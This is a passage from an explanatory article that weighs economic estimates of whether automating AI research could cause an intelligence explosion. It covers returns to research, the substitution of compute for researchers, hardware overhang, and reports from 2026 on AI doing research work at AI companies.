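Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a field's algorithms have improved with how fast its research workforce has grown. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their figures for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, though two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. They calculate that if r stayed at the central estimates and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

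That calculation uses an average in which doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. Economists usually assume that the rate would no more than double, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. With that limit and the same r, a tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months to reach, so the assumption affects the date more than the conclusion.

A bigger problem is that these estimates come from years when compute was growing fast. Some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from scale-dependent innovations, which would have helped much less on fixed hardware. On the other hand, most estimates leave out post-training. Eth and Davidson raise their guess to between 1 and 4 to allow for post-training and new capabilities, then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware is fixed. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range extends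 to both sides of the threshold.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

On fixed hardware, the number of automated researchers might grow 1,000-fold while the compute available for their experiments stayed the same. How much the extra researchers would achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input (here, researchers) can replace another (compute).

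A taxi firm with ten cars gains nothing from putting 1,000 drivers on the same shift instead of ten. The elasticity of substitution between its cars and drivers is zero. With a higher elasticity, extra workers can partly make up for missing equipment. The table shows how much research output grows if only the number of researchers increases, using a standard economic formula that gives researchers and compute equal weight.

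| Elasticity | 1,000 times the researchers | A million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | Just under 2-fold | Just under 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold | About 250,000-fold |

When the elasticity is below 1, adding researchers cannot raise output past a certain ceiling. Progress could then keep accelerating only if earlier discoveries by themselves made later ones easier. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then also produce an intelligence explosion.

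They tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of four companies between 2014 and 2024: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. For each company and year, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by using a lot more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes.

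Measured this way, the elasticity was 2.58. At that value, when the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would then be possible if r were high enough.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second specification. Researchers building a large model may need to run experiments of nearly the same size, so they counted how many frontier-sized experiments a company can run instead of how much compute it has. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra AI researchers can't make up for a lack of compute, just as extra taxi drivers can't make up for a lack of cars.

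The same behaviour can produce both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay constant, frontier training runs come to use 100 times as much compute, and a company keeps running one frontier-sized experiment for every 50 employees. Its compute per employee has risen 100-fold after a tenfold fall in price, which implies an elasticity of 2. But each frontier-sized experiment now costs ten times as much, and the company still runs as many per employee, which implies an elasticity of 0.

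The answer therefore depends mainly on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle that, and their figure for research compute is the weakest. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. That amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments is constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

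*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later, very different estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error that was the same every year wouldn't affect the elasticity, but a change over time in the ratio of experiment compute to training compute would.

The more optimistic result is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although too close to distinguish from it.

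### Working around fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson think automated researchers could find ways to get by with less compute. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But if developers use the same efficiency gains to build more capable models, as Whitfill and Wu's second specification assumes, an experiment at the new frontier takes as much compute as before.

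Smaller experiments would help more if researchers could use them to predict results at full size. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If every full-sized experiment could shrink by that much, the same chips could run 1,000 times as many. That would be a large gain, but it would happen only once unless AI researchers kept getting better at these predictions. Many innovations that look good at small scale fail at large scale, so some big tests would probably still be necessary.

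Automated researchers could also save compute by finding bugs before an experiment starts, stopping an experiment as soon as the result is clear, or concentrating on post-training methods that don't need huge runs. These ideas are plausible, but nobody has measured how much compute a very large automated workforce would save by using them.

Time is another constraint, because training a frontier model can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. He proves that capability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each generation takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 in a year, however large each improvement is.

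In the example with r = 1.2, the 31st round would have to take less than a day. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink indefinitely. Growth could still be very fast under his result, because each generation could bring a larger improvement than the last. Eth and Davidson point out that training runs could also get shorter. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a run to a third of its length and still use a tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

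Running more copies of an AI may also be less useful than it sounds. Ord says that models of this kind describe an "efficiency explosion", since the AI needs less computing power to run but doesn't necessarily become more intelligent. If some research tasks are too hard for it, a million copies could all get stuck on them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* allows for this by assuming that people always have to do some share of the tasks. In its model, better technology gets more automated research out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

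### How strong is the feedback today?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still do part of the research. In their main model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if each gain leads to another at least as large after one trip around this loop.

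By their rough figures, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so doubling research effort should double algorithmic efficiency, which should add about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must increase it by about 15%.

The actual increase seems to be smaller. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 said Claude made them about four times as productive. This works out to about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises the research effort by only about 48%, and the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

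Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and because labour is only one of the inputs to research. But they also expect the benefit per point to be rising. GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4 helped researchers far more than GPT-2's improvements on GPT-1 did.

The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI now guesses, and research effort still grows only threefold, the required increase falls from 15% to about 7% per point. The estimated 9% would then be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth would raise the threshold again, so it is reasonable to guess that the loop is still too weak, though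 the data are poor.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is also compatible with Eth and Davidson's argument, because it covers AI that helps with some of the research, while Eth and Davidson estimated what would happen after AI had automated all of it. A loop that is too weak today could become strong enough as AI takes over more tasks.

It could also strengthen only briefly. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, but further progress would depend entirely on the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

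METR saw something similar on a small scale when it had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general.

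Hardware can grow too. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and those chips help produce still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic effects add to the software loop. They roughly estimate the software loop's strength at about 0.56, so the economic loops would need to supply another 0.44 for the total to reach 1. Growth in hardware could therefore sustain an acceleration that software couldn't sustain alone, but hardware could grow only as fast as companies could build chip factories and data centres.

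### What happens to the spare hardware?

The fixed-hardware models don't predict how much computing power will be available when AI first becomes able to do the research. Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman argued in a 2010 talk that this amount could determine whether the change is sudden or gradual. Sandberg (2010) summarized the talk in *Why early singularities are softer*.

If hardware is the limiting factor, somebody will build human-level AI as soon as a project can afford a computer powerful enough to run it. The AI will use nearly all of that computer, leaving little capacity for extra copies. Further progress will have to wait for more hardware, so it will be fairly gradual.

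If software is the limiting factor, computers will continue to improve for years while researchers look for the missing idea. When they find it, there will be a hardware overhang, meaning enough spare computing power to run many copies of the AI or much faster versions immediately. Suppose the computing power a project can afford grows 2.5-fold a year. A project that finds the idea ten years after its computer became powerful enough to run one copy can run about 9,500.

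Sandberg and Shulman concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early, gradual change, while pessimists should expect a late, sudden one. They leaned towards thinking that software was the bottleneck, because hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about 20-fold, without a comparable improvement in AI. They also thought that some discoveries had to follow one another, so 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten years.

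Their argument covers the computing power needed to run an AI but not to train one. If we count both, 2026 is a mixture of the two cases. Companies already have far more compute than they need to run one copy of their best model. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. An AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that allow up to eight hours of work, so OpenAI's chips could do the equivalent of 20 million researcher-days of work in one day. They put the uncertainty at a factor of ten either way.

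If AI could do everything a human researcher does at today's running costs, this would be exactly the kind of overhang Sandberg and Shulman described. But the first systems that can do a researcher's whole job might cost much more to run. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which an AI needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

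In 2026, training and experiments look closer to the hardware-limited case, because AI capability has risen in steps rather than all at once after a long wait. If extra researchers can easily substitute for compute in experiments, the spare capacity to run copies of the AI could make the change sudden. Otherwise, most of those copies would have to wait for experiments. A missing idea, such as the better algorithm for continual learning that Sutton and Javed want, could still produce a large hardware overhang if it arrived late.

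### AI research by AI in 2026

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that in August AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. Anthropic rated the work with its own models, so no outsider has confirmed the figure. By May, AI was writing more than 80% of the company's approved code.

Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two results are consistent, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. AI's help with tasks that people still lead could add to the speed-up, while waiting for experiments would reduce it.

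Anthropic also tested research judgement directly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 Claude models, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This suggests that AI is improving at more than writing code, but Anthropic selected and ran the test itself.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 failed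 some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff could solve in hours or days.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam was less impressed, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index had also stayed close to its earlier trend. A steady pace doesn't prove that AI is contributing little, because some of the new AI labour may be making up for ideas getting harder to find. But for acceleration to sustain itself, the pace would have to keep rising, and the index doesn't clearly show that yet.
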